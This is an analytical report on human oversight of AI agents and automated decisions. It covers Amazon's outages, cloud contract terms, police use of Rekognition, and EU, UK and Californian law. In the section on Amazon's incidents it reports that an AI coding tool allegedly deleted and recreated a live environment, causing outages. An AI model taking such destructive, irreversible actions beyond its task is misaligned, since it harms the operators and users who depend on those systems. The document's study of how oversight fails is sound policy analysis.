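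The argument leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes can do to people outside the company. Amazon bears the loss when an agent breaks its website, but an underpayment hurts the owner of the scraped car. A company that weighs its own risk of falling behind against that of an outage could easily choose fewer pauses than that owner would want.

### Amazon's own incidents

Two sets of failures at Amazon are relevant to this argument, though the company disputes how far AI was to blame. The first set was two AWS outages in December 2025. According to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*, several reports blamed an AI coding tool that had permission to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Press reports linked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to at least one of the outages.

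Amazon called both outages "extremely limited". It said one affected a single service in parts of mainland China and the other affected nothing that AWS customers would see. It has also attributed such incidents to what the tool had permission to do. The much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which took down Reddit and Fortnite among others, was unrelated to AI coding tools. An error in the system that matches internet names to addresses caused it.

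The two explanations of the December outages could both be true. The tool may have chosen a destructive step, as the reports suggest, and somebody may have given it too much access, as Amazon suggests. Brandwine's example of an agent that deletes a database to upgrade it is very similar. A fixed ban on deleting live systems would probably have prevented the damage, which counts in favour of his proposal. But a careful colleague might also have refused the deletion, and we cannot tell from the incidents which safeguard would have been more reliable.

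Amazon's explanation also shows how holding owners responsible can suit a company that sells agents. If every failure is an access problem, the fault lies with the person who set the permissions, not the product. That may be fair when an engineer ignored clear advice, but it is less fair if the tool requests broad access by default, or if nobody could have guessed that it would delete a system to repair it.

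The other failures hit Amazon's shopping site in early 2026 and included a six-hour outage that Amazon attributed to "a software code deployment". The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting of engineers about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each had widespread effects. The note listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards as one contributing factor. Military Times writes that AI coding tools apparently caused the outages, but PC Gamer links only some of the incidents to those tools.

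Amazon responded by adding human review. According to PC Gamer, the note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. A few months later, Brandwine told The Register that people quickly get worse at approving things.

The two positions are partly compatible. A senior engineer who reviews a finished code change knows the system, can read the whole change and can ask its author about it, whereas someone who approves an agent's commands may have to do so several times a minute. The engineer's review is closer to the insurer's approval of a new payment limit than to a clerk's approval of the 200th payment of the day.

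That difference will disappear if she has too many changes to review. Amazon has laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, according to the Financial Times, and one long-serving employee described a growing workload that "just feels untenable". A sign-off rule gives senior engineers more to read but no more time. If they start approving changes without reading them, the sign-offs will look the same in Amazon's records as before.

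## How contracts divide responsibility between cloud provider and customer

Amazon holds its employees responsible for what their AI agents do, and AWS's contracts hold customers responsible in much the same way. AWS, Microsoft and Google all require some human oversight of important decisions, and the customer is responsible for both carrying out the review and its result. However, none of the three providers defines that oversight precisely enough to distinguish a careful review from a careless one.

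### What the three policies require

AWS requires oversight, testing and other safeguards for "consequential decisions", which include those affecting a person's fundamental rights, health or safety. Its examples include medical diagnosis, court proceedings, hiring, credit and government benefits. The list is open-ended and does not mention insurance. An insurer could argue that a claim for minor property damage does not affect anyone's fundamental rights, but a claim for a broken leg would be harder to exclude.

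The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct goes further, requiring "appropriate human oversight" of every application that customers build with its AI services. It also forbids decisions without such oversight where the application could seriously affect someone's finances, legal position, job prospects or human rights, or could cause physical or psychological harm. Customers whose systems act on their own must give people the means to monitor those systems, detect anomalies and intervene, especially before irreversible harm. A human on the loop could be enough to meet this last requirement.

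Microsoft also requires customers to disclose AI decisions so that users are unlikely to think a human made them. This rule could apply to nominal human reviews. If the insurer refused a claim in a letter signed by a clerk who had only pressed a button, the driver might well think the clerk had made the decision. Microsoft does not specify how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human.

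Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the only one of the three to name insurance. It forbids automated decisions made "without human supervision" in high-risk domains if they materially harm individual rights. On a plain reading, an unsupervised agent could pay claims but not refuse them. An underpayment is harder to classify, because a claim paid at 148 instead of 1,480 looks like an approval. Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, and the policy covers only generative AI in products that refer to it.

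| | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Consequential ones, such as hiring, credit and medical diagnosis | Those that may seriously affect a person's finances, rights, opportunities or health | Automated ones that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains |
| Insurance named | No | No | Yes |
| What oversight means | Not defined | Not defined, but it should let customers find and reduce undesirable behaviour | Not defined |
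| After a breach | AWS may investigate and enforce its policy | The customer may lose access, at Microsoft's sole discretion | Notices, then possible restrictions for repeated breaches |

The last entry for Google comes from the help page for the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, where Google also offers an appeal. Google looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, and its examples include fraud, illegal content and attacks on its services. A customer's lack of supervision would be much harder to detect this way, because the same prompt and output could come from a customer with ten careful reviewers or with none.

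None of the three companies sets a minimum catch rate, a minimum time per case or a list of facts the reviewer must see. An insurer could therefore claim to comply even if its clerk saw only "issue_payment" and two buttons. AWS could object that this review was not "appropriate", but the word is vague enough for the insurer to disagree. AWS has some reason to keep the wording vague, because it has millions of customers and one detailed rule could hardly suit both a photo library and a hospital. But it could keep the general rule and add a stricter one for particular uses, as it has done for the police.

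In its service terms of May 2026, AWS promises to defend customers against claims that the output of certain generative AI services infringes intellectual property, and to pay any final judgment, subject to exceptions. The promise does not cover errors such as a payment to the wrong garage.

### Police use of Rekognition

Amazon's rules for police use of Rekognition show what can happen to a human-review requirement in practice. Rekognition compares a suspect's photograph with a collection of faces and gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, began using Rekognition in 2017, according to Boghani's *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement* (2020).

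In 2018, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon objected to the settings, saying that the default threshold of 80% was wrong for public safety and recommending 99%, according to extracts from its reply in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*.

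Amazon's earlier advice was looser. POGO's *About-Face*, a timeline by a group that monitors the US government, lists an Amazon blog post featuring a police customer that used an 85% threshold. On the day the ACLU released its results, an Amazon spokesperson recommended at least 95%, and a company blog post recommended 99%.

Early in 2019, the sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it used no threshold. Its system, which POGO reports Amazon had helped to develop, showed investigators the five closest faces, however low their scores. According to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, officers ran more than 1,000 searches in a year. If each search returned five different people, at least four of them were not the person in the photograph, so the system put forward the wrong person at least 4,000 times.

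The sheriff's office had a reasonable defence. It treated the results as leads and did not let investigators take enforcement action on a lead alone, so there was a human in the loop under the strict definition. Gizmodo also found a slide showing a correct match that scored only 96.03%, so a 99% threshold might have hidden the right person.

But deputies saw the five faces without their confidence scores, according to Business Insider, which cited the Washington Post. Amazon had told the Post that police could search with sketches of suspects but should "pay close attention to the confidence" of the results, which the deputies could not do without the scores.

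Amazon blamed a low confidence threshold for the errors in the ACLU's test, but it later accepted a sheriff's office using no threshold. According to POGO, an AWS manager defended the office by saying that people reviewed every lead. Amazon also said that ignoring its recommended 99% threshold was not irresponsible use, and it would not tell Gizmodo whether it tracked customers' thresholds. Its later guidelines again recommended 99%.

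AWS added a human review requirement to its contract terms in early 2020. Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that it had first consulted police customers and civil society groups. If a law enforcement agency uses Rekognition to help identify someone, and acting on the result could affect that person's civil liberties, the current terms require an appropriately trained reviewer to decide whether to act. The reviewer must base the decision on their own "independent examination of the identification evidence". The agency must also train its staff and publicly disclose how it uses face recognition.

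This is much more specific than "appropriate human oversight" because it identifies the decision, the reviewer's training and the material to examine. These clauses do not include the 99% threshold, which remains a recommendation.

The phrase "independent examination" could still be read to mean that an officer simply looks at the two faces again, which may add little. In *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, AWS insists on human judgement in policing but also cites a US government study that found software could outperform people at recognising faces. An officer would probably learn more from evidence that Rekognition never had, such as proof that the suspect was in another city that day.

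In June 2020, Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition's face-matching feature for a year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. Amazon extended the ban indefinitely in May 2021, and it still appears in the AWS terms of May 2026. The ban applies to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, but not to searches for missing people.

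Amazon's terms define "law enforcement agency" but not "police department", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a federal agency like the FBI. When a Justice Department disclosure raised questions about the FBI, Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation, according to Computer Weekly.

### What Amazon knew about compliance

In a September 2019 Frontline interview (*Andy Jassy*), Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, said he did not think Amazon knew how many police departments used Rekognition. He said the "vast majority" of those it knew about followed its guidance, and that Amazon had "conversations" with the others. He also said Amazon had never received a report of police misuse and would suspend a customer if it had documented proof.

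The lack of reports is weak evidence, because someone who does not know that software identified them cannot complain to the company that made it. Boghani describes a man facing drug charges in Florida whose arrest report did not mention that face recognition had identified him. He learned this only when he questioned the detectives under oath.

Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that trained staff read every abuse report, and that in more than five years nobody had reported Rekognition being used in the harmful way a shareholder proposal described. It also said it had turned down customers whose plans would break its rules. These statements do not show how often police officers carried out the independent examination the contract requires.

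A shareholder proposal for a report on how Amazon vets its customers won 16.79% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*.

### Microsoft's approval before use

Microsoft's Limited Access programme requires customers to register and describe their intended use before they can use some services. Microsoft accepts only certain uses and only customers that it manages directly, and it usually replies within five to ten business days. In July 2025, these services included face identification, celebrity recognition and synthetic voices.

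The programme also applied to existing customers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gave them a year to apply and said that those without approval would lose access to face recognition from 30 June 2023.

Microsoft does not approve US police departments to use its face recognition. When customers set up the Face service, they must agree that it will not be used by or for a US police department. Microsoft's code of conduct also bans police anywhere in the world from using real-time face recognition on body cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

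Requiring approval before access is a stronger control than waiting for complaints, because a customer without approval cannot start, and the control doesn't depend on the people in the photographs discovering a problem. A customer could still misdescribe its plans or break its promise once it had access. The provider also cannot tell from an approval given in advance whether reviewers are still paying attention a year later.

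Microsoft's Limited Access policy would not help the insurer's claimants either, because it did not cover ordinary document reading. An insurer using Microsoft's document service could therefore set up its review without asking Microsoft.

### What a model update does to the insurer's review

The insurer also depends on AWS not to change its service in a way that disrupts a working review process. In its notes on Rekognition, AWS warns that changes to the service may lead to different outputs and advises customers to consider retesting periodically. AWS does not promise in those notes to announce such changes in advance. The same problem would arise with Textract.

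Suppose AWS improves Textract, and the new version makes 20% fewer errors on the insurer's 10,000 daily forms. It also gives higher confidence scores, so only half as many forms fall below the insurer's threshold. The clerks still catch 80% of the errors in the forms they review.

| Per day (invented figures) | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Forms with an error | 224 | 180 |
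| Forms sent to clerks | 1,200 | 600 |
| Wrong forms among them | 180 | 90 |
| Errors the clerks catch | 144 | 72 |
| Wrong forms passed without review | 44 | 90 |
| All errors left | 80 | 108 |

The model is better, but 35% more errors get through because the old threshold no longer sends enough of them to the clerks. The clerks would not notice, since 15% of the forms in their queue are wrong both before and after the change. Their manager might welcome the shorter queue.

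The insurer's 2% random sample would detect this change slowly. It would contain about 1.8 errors a day instead of 0.9, and would reach the alarm level of four on only about one day in nine. The insurer could detect the change sooner by running the same few hundred old forms through Textract every morning. If their scores suddenly change, the service has probably changed. The insurer would then have to compare new readings with the original forms and choose a new threshold.

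The clerks may need retraining as well. If the old version often confused 1 with 7, they will have learned to look closely at digits. The new version might read digits well but more often put the driver's excess in the "Repair cost" field. A test seeded with the old version's mistakes would then overstate how many of the new version's mistakes the clerks catch.

### Why the cloud providers do not inspect reviews

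There appears to be no public report of AWS, Microsoft or Google checking how well a customer's reviewers worked, or cutting off a customer for having no human review, though such a case could have ended privately. The nearest examples are Jassy's "conversations" with police departments and Microsoft's removal of face recognition from unapproved customers, neither of which involved a published test of reviewers.

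Cloud providers' main reason for making customers responsible is that customers build and control the application. Teresa Carlson, an Amazon vice-president, said in 2018 that the company often did not know everything government agencies did with the tools it supplied, according to Privacy SOS. Andy Jassy, then chief executive of AWS, told Frontline that customers could combine any of its 165 services as they liked, and that the people who use a technology must be responsible for it. Microsoft also leaves oversight to its customers.

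Privacy is another reason, since few insurers would want AWS staff reading their claimants' medical reports. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes fully automatic checks, so no person at AWS reads what customers send to a model or receive from it. Even when AWS consultants help build the system, the AWS terms require the customer to keep them out of the live system and make the customer solely responsible for testing and running it.

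But privacy doesn't rule out every use of customers' data. Unless the insurer opts out, the same terms let AWS store the forms that Textract processes and use them to improve the service. AWS may therefore use the insurer's claim forms without knowing whether anyone at the insurer checked them.

AWS could learn more without reading any claims by asking customers that make consequential decisions for the results of their latest seeded test, including wrong refusals. Customers already agree to give AWS information about their intended uses and compliance when it asks. They could still make their results look better than they were, and AWS would have to decide what result was good enough, which might expose it to blame when a review failed. It would also risk losing business to a competitor that didn't ask for test results.

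These contracts are of little use to the owner of the scraped car. Amazon lets anyone report suspected abuse of AWS through a website or by email, but the owner would first have to know that the insurer uses AWS and that nobody had checked the claim.

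## What the law counts as human oversight

Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers of certain AI systems must ensure that a person can understand, override and stop those systems. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK, and new privacy rules in California, depend instead on whether a person really took part in a particular decision. An insurer could satisfy the AI Act by giving a trained clerk a good interface, but still fail the test of real participation if the clerk approved everything without reading it.

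The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are either used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or part of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers them subject to its rules for AI systems.

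### What Article 14 requires of a system

The Act calls the organisation that supplies an AI system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk system to build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Suppose an agent sets prices for life insurance and proposes a high premium because it has read "ex-smoker" as "smoker". The provider must enable the person who oversees the agent to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

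- understand what the agent can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, such as a sudden rise in the share of smokers
- remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly, for example by seeing which answers raised the premium
- disregard, override or reverse the output, here by restoring the lower price
- stop the agent with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

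The list covers what a person must be *able* to do. It does not require anyone to check each premium before the customer receives it, so a human on the loop could be enough.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with authority have each verified it. AWS's contract requires only one trained reviewer when police use its face-matching service. However, EU or national law can waive the EU rule's second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which leaves a large gap.

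The duty on automation bias is weak. A provider must help reviewers stay aware of the bias, which a warning on the screen might achieve, but doesn't have to show that they resist it. The trial of AI-trained doctors gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working context that cause the bias. The insurer controls much of that context, including how many applications an underwriter must decide in a day.

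There is also no settled way to test compliance. The 2025 position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the pricing agent has an override button, while one running an experiment would give underwriters some wrong premiums and count how often they used the button.

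Technical standards may eventually help. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on Article 14.

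### What Article 26 requires of the people

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The amendments of July 2026 left this wording unchanged, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated law.

For the pricing agent, this would mean an underwriter who knows how smoking affects life expectancy, has learned where the agent tends to go wrong, and has the authority to change a premium. Article 26 doesn't define "support". It could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no maximum number of files per hour and no minimum catch rate. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and doesn't mention incentives, so an underwriter whose bonus depends on the number of policies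 sold could meet all four requirements without having what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

Deployers also have duties that extend oversight beyond individual cases. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them. Financial institutions, probably including most insurers, can fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules that already apply to them.

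IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that company teams asked about Article 26 point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. An inspector would need training records and examples of premiums the underwriter has overruled to see whether that underwriter has authority in practice.

### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

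| Type of system | Examples | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit scoring, life-insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other help. Parliament and the member states chose these fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

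Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system launched before the relevant date falls within the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An insurer that starts using a pricing agent in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might therefore never have to comply with Article 14 for that agent, whereas one that starts in January 2028 must comply at once. An agent running on a rented model will probably change before long, but whether a cloud provider's model update counts as a significant design change will need an official answer.

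### Life-insurance prices are covered but claims are not

Annex III's only insurance-specific entry covers AI that assesses individuals' risks or sets their prices for life and health insurance, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The entry does not cover motor insurance or claims handling. In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that reviews life-insurance applications by age, health and family history is high-risk. A system that decides whether a health-insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay, falls outside this entry.

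The motor insurer's claims agent therefore probably falls outside Articles 14 and 26, as would an agent that refused to pay for someone's cancer treatment. A similar agent would be high-risk if a public authority used it to refuse sickness benefit. High-risk status depends on the purposes that lawmakers chose to list, and a single refusal can do as much harm when the agent's purpose is not listed as when it is. Even specialists can give a different impression. When IAPP contrasts harmless chatbots with more serious uses, it groups routing insurance claims with ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness.

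These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. By early December 2026, the Commission appeared not to have issued a final version or any guidelines on Article 14.

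An insurer's pricing agent remains high-risk even if the insurer adds a human reviewer. In the Irish law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft's reasoning, human involvement does not change what a system is for, and the law requires oversight because the system is high-risk.

Human review can still affect whether Article 14 applies to a system. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission's examples include a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because the tool only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. An agency could claim this exemption just by instructing its staff to do that review. If they then read only the summaries, a mistake in a summary could decide the case, and the system would have avoided Article 14 even though the required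 review never took place.

### How a customer becomes the legal provider

The cloud provider is often not the "provider" in the Act's sense. The Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*). A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system "under its authority" for non-personal purposes (quoted by VDE, a German engineering association). A company can be both a provider and a deployer.

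Suppose the motor insurer starts selling life insurance. It rents a language model through Amazon Bedrock, gives it application forms and mortality tables, and has it propose premiums. AWS supplied a general-purpose model, but the insurer developed it into a system for pricing life insurance and uses that system under its own name. The insurer is therefore both the provider and the deployer.

The insurer could also become the provider without building anything. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer or another company can become the provider: putting its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, gives the example of a Swiss bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rate the credit of someone living in the EU.

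| What the insurer does | Legal provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a finished life-pricing agent from a cloud company | The cloud company | The insurer |
| Sells or uses that agent under its own brand | The insurer, though a contract can allocate the duties differently | The insurer |
| Builds a pricing agent on a rented model | The insurer | The insurer |
| Has a general-purpose chatbot set life premiums | The insurer | The insurer |

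In the last three cases, the insurer must make the system fit for human oversight under Article 14 and assign people to oversee it under Article 26. It must also document how the system works and have the system's conformity assessed, although it cannot inspect the model's internals.

The Omnibus gave such companies a stronger claim to assistance. When a customer changes a system's purpose, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on what information and access they will give. An insurer that builds on a rented model should probably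 rely on this second paragraph, because it has no equivalent opt-out.

Under the Commission's draft, merely excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system from being high-risk if the company's examples or marketing promote such uses. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. AWS's policy permits consequential decisions if the customer provides oversight, so a ready-made, general-purpose agent sold on those terms might be high-risk from the start, with AWS as its legal provider. This reading would not cover everything AWS rents out, because a model on its own is not a system under the Act. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle where the boundary lies.

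### The Commission's test for reviewed text

The Commission's clearest statement so far on what counts as real review concerns published text. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission published guidelines on this duty on 12 November 2026. According to the law firm Jones Walker's analysis, *Label Me This* (2026), the reviewer must at least check the facts, and "cursory editorial approval" does not count. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off.

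These guidelines do not cover claims or premiums, but they show that the Commission can describe a review by the work it involves. An equivalent rule for payments would be easy to write. It would require the reviewer to compare the invoice with the request, and any later change by the agent would cancel the approval.

One part already affects the insurer because it requires agents that deal with people to disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. An agent that emails a driver to ask for a photograph must therefore identify itself as the insurer's AI.

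### When a decision is "solely" automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers any industry. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a claim would often have such an effect, since the driver's contract entitles him to payment.

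Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in final form in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies the machine's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

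The Court of Justice extended the rule to scores in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court was concerned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the company that effectively made the decision would not be answerable for it.

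The judgment concerns credit scores, but its reasoning could apply elsewhere. If the insurer bought a fraud score for each driver and its clerks refused nearly every claim from drivers who scored above 90, a court could find that the score decided those claims. Textract's confidence score is different because it doesn't assess the driver.

Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An insurer whose human review is only nominal may be worse off than one that openly automates, because it believes it has a human in the loop and so never sets up these safeguards.

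### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When judging this, a company must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

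The new law is more permissive and generally lets companies make significant decisions automatically if they inform the person and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, so a claim for a broken leg gets more protection than one for a scraped door.

The ICO explains what "meaningful" requires in its guidance on AI and data protection, which it first wrote for the older law. Reviewers must take an active part and should not apply the system's recommendation as a matter of routine. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they must weigh it against all the available data and any additional factors.

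California's privacy regulator adopted a more exact test in 2025. From 1 January 2027, its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person:

1. knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
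3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition is the most useful because it describes something the reviewer must do, whereas a company could meet the first and third with a training course and a job description.

The test applies to significant decisions about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Employment decisions include firing, so the rules would protect the insurer's clerks. The list does not include insurance, but a separate California law for health insurers, SB 1120, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

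### A clerk who approves 300 claims an hour

Suppose the motor insurer's agent proposes paying each claim in full, in part or not at all, and a clerk approves 300 proposals an hour, which gives her 12 seconds for each. If comparing an invoice with a request takes at least 20 seconds, she could properly review at most 180 an hour, even without a break.

| Rule | Does it cover motor claims? | Result for the clerk |
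|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Probably not | No speed limit even if it did, though she may lack "support" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the effect on the person is significant | Probably solely automated where she had no real influence |
| UK law | Yes, on the same condition | Probably no meaningful involvement in those cases |
| California's privacy rules | No | Would fail the second condition for claims she did not analyse |

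The GDPR and the British law apply to each decision separately, so an average of 12 seconds isn't enough to determine whether her involvement is meaningful. She might approve 280 full payments in three seconds each, which takes 14 minutes, and spend the remaining 46 minutes on 20 proposed refusals. That gives her two minutes and 18 seconds for each refusal, which could well be meaningful involvement if the screen shows her the documents. Few people would object to her approving the full payments without studying them.

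A harmful decision could be hidden among the 280. If the agent misreads 1,480 as 148, the claim looks like a full payment and a clerk spends three seconds on it. The owner of the scraped car would then lose most of the money through a decision in which no person took any real part, whatever the log recorded. To defend its process, the insurer would need evidence that its clerks catch such errors, which it could get from a seeded test.

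### Enforcement

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply until December 2027, so no authority can fine anyone for breaching them yet. From then on, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Courts and regulators have already enforced Article 22 of the GDPR. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the closures as automated decisions. The drivers did not have to prove that the reviewers were careless. An insurer whose only record of human review is a list of approvals and times could also struggle to show that the review was more than symbolic.

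In 2021, Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho, a food-delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million, partly because its riders had no proper way to obtain human intervention in decisions made by its algorithms. Both cases involved delivery or driving platforms, whose workers could compare experiences and had unions or campaigners to help them, unlike the owner of a scraped car who is paid too little.

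### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, some of which restrict solely automated decisions while others protect human discretion or require "meaningful" involvement. He found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that relying on it legitimises the use of faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, and a vendor can say that its product only advises, so when something goes wrong, the blame shifts from them to the person who reviewed the case.

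The insurer could use its clerks in the same way. If drivers complain that the agent refuses too many claims, a manager can reply that a person checks each refusal. This makes the process sound fair without addressing whether the agent should propose refusals at all.

Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Before the agency starts, the public should be able to review that justification, and a democratic body should approve it. A private insurer has no voters to consult, so a supervisory authority would have to take on that role.

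One reply is in the text of Article 14, which describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include risk management and accuracy. On paper, having a reviewer does not excuse a bad pricing model, because the model must meet those requirements anyway. This protection works only if authorities check the other requirements as seriously as they check for a reviewer, and it does not cover motor claims, where none of those requirements apply.

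Johann Laux gave a different reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts the evidence that overseers are unreliable, since they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He argues that democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and that the same approach can be used for AI oversight. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and having several people decide together. The insurer might apply these principles by rotating clerks between tasks and having an assessor recheck some of their decisions. Group decisions do not always help, since a majority vote increased the misses in the blood cell experiment.

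Laux answers the first of Green's points better than the second. Better-organised clerks would catch more errors, but they could still make an agent look respectable when the insurer should not be using it. Green's demand for evidence before launch is relevant to both points, because an insurer that has to publish its clerks' catch rate cannot reassure people just by saying it has clerks. None of the laws described here requires the insurer to measure that rate.
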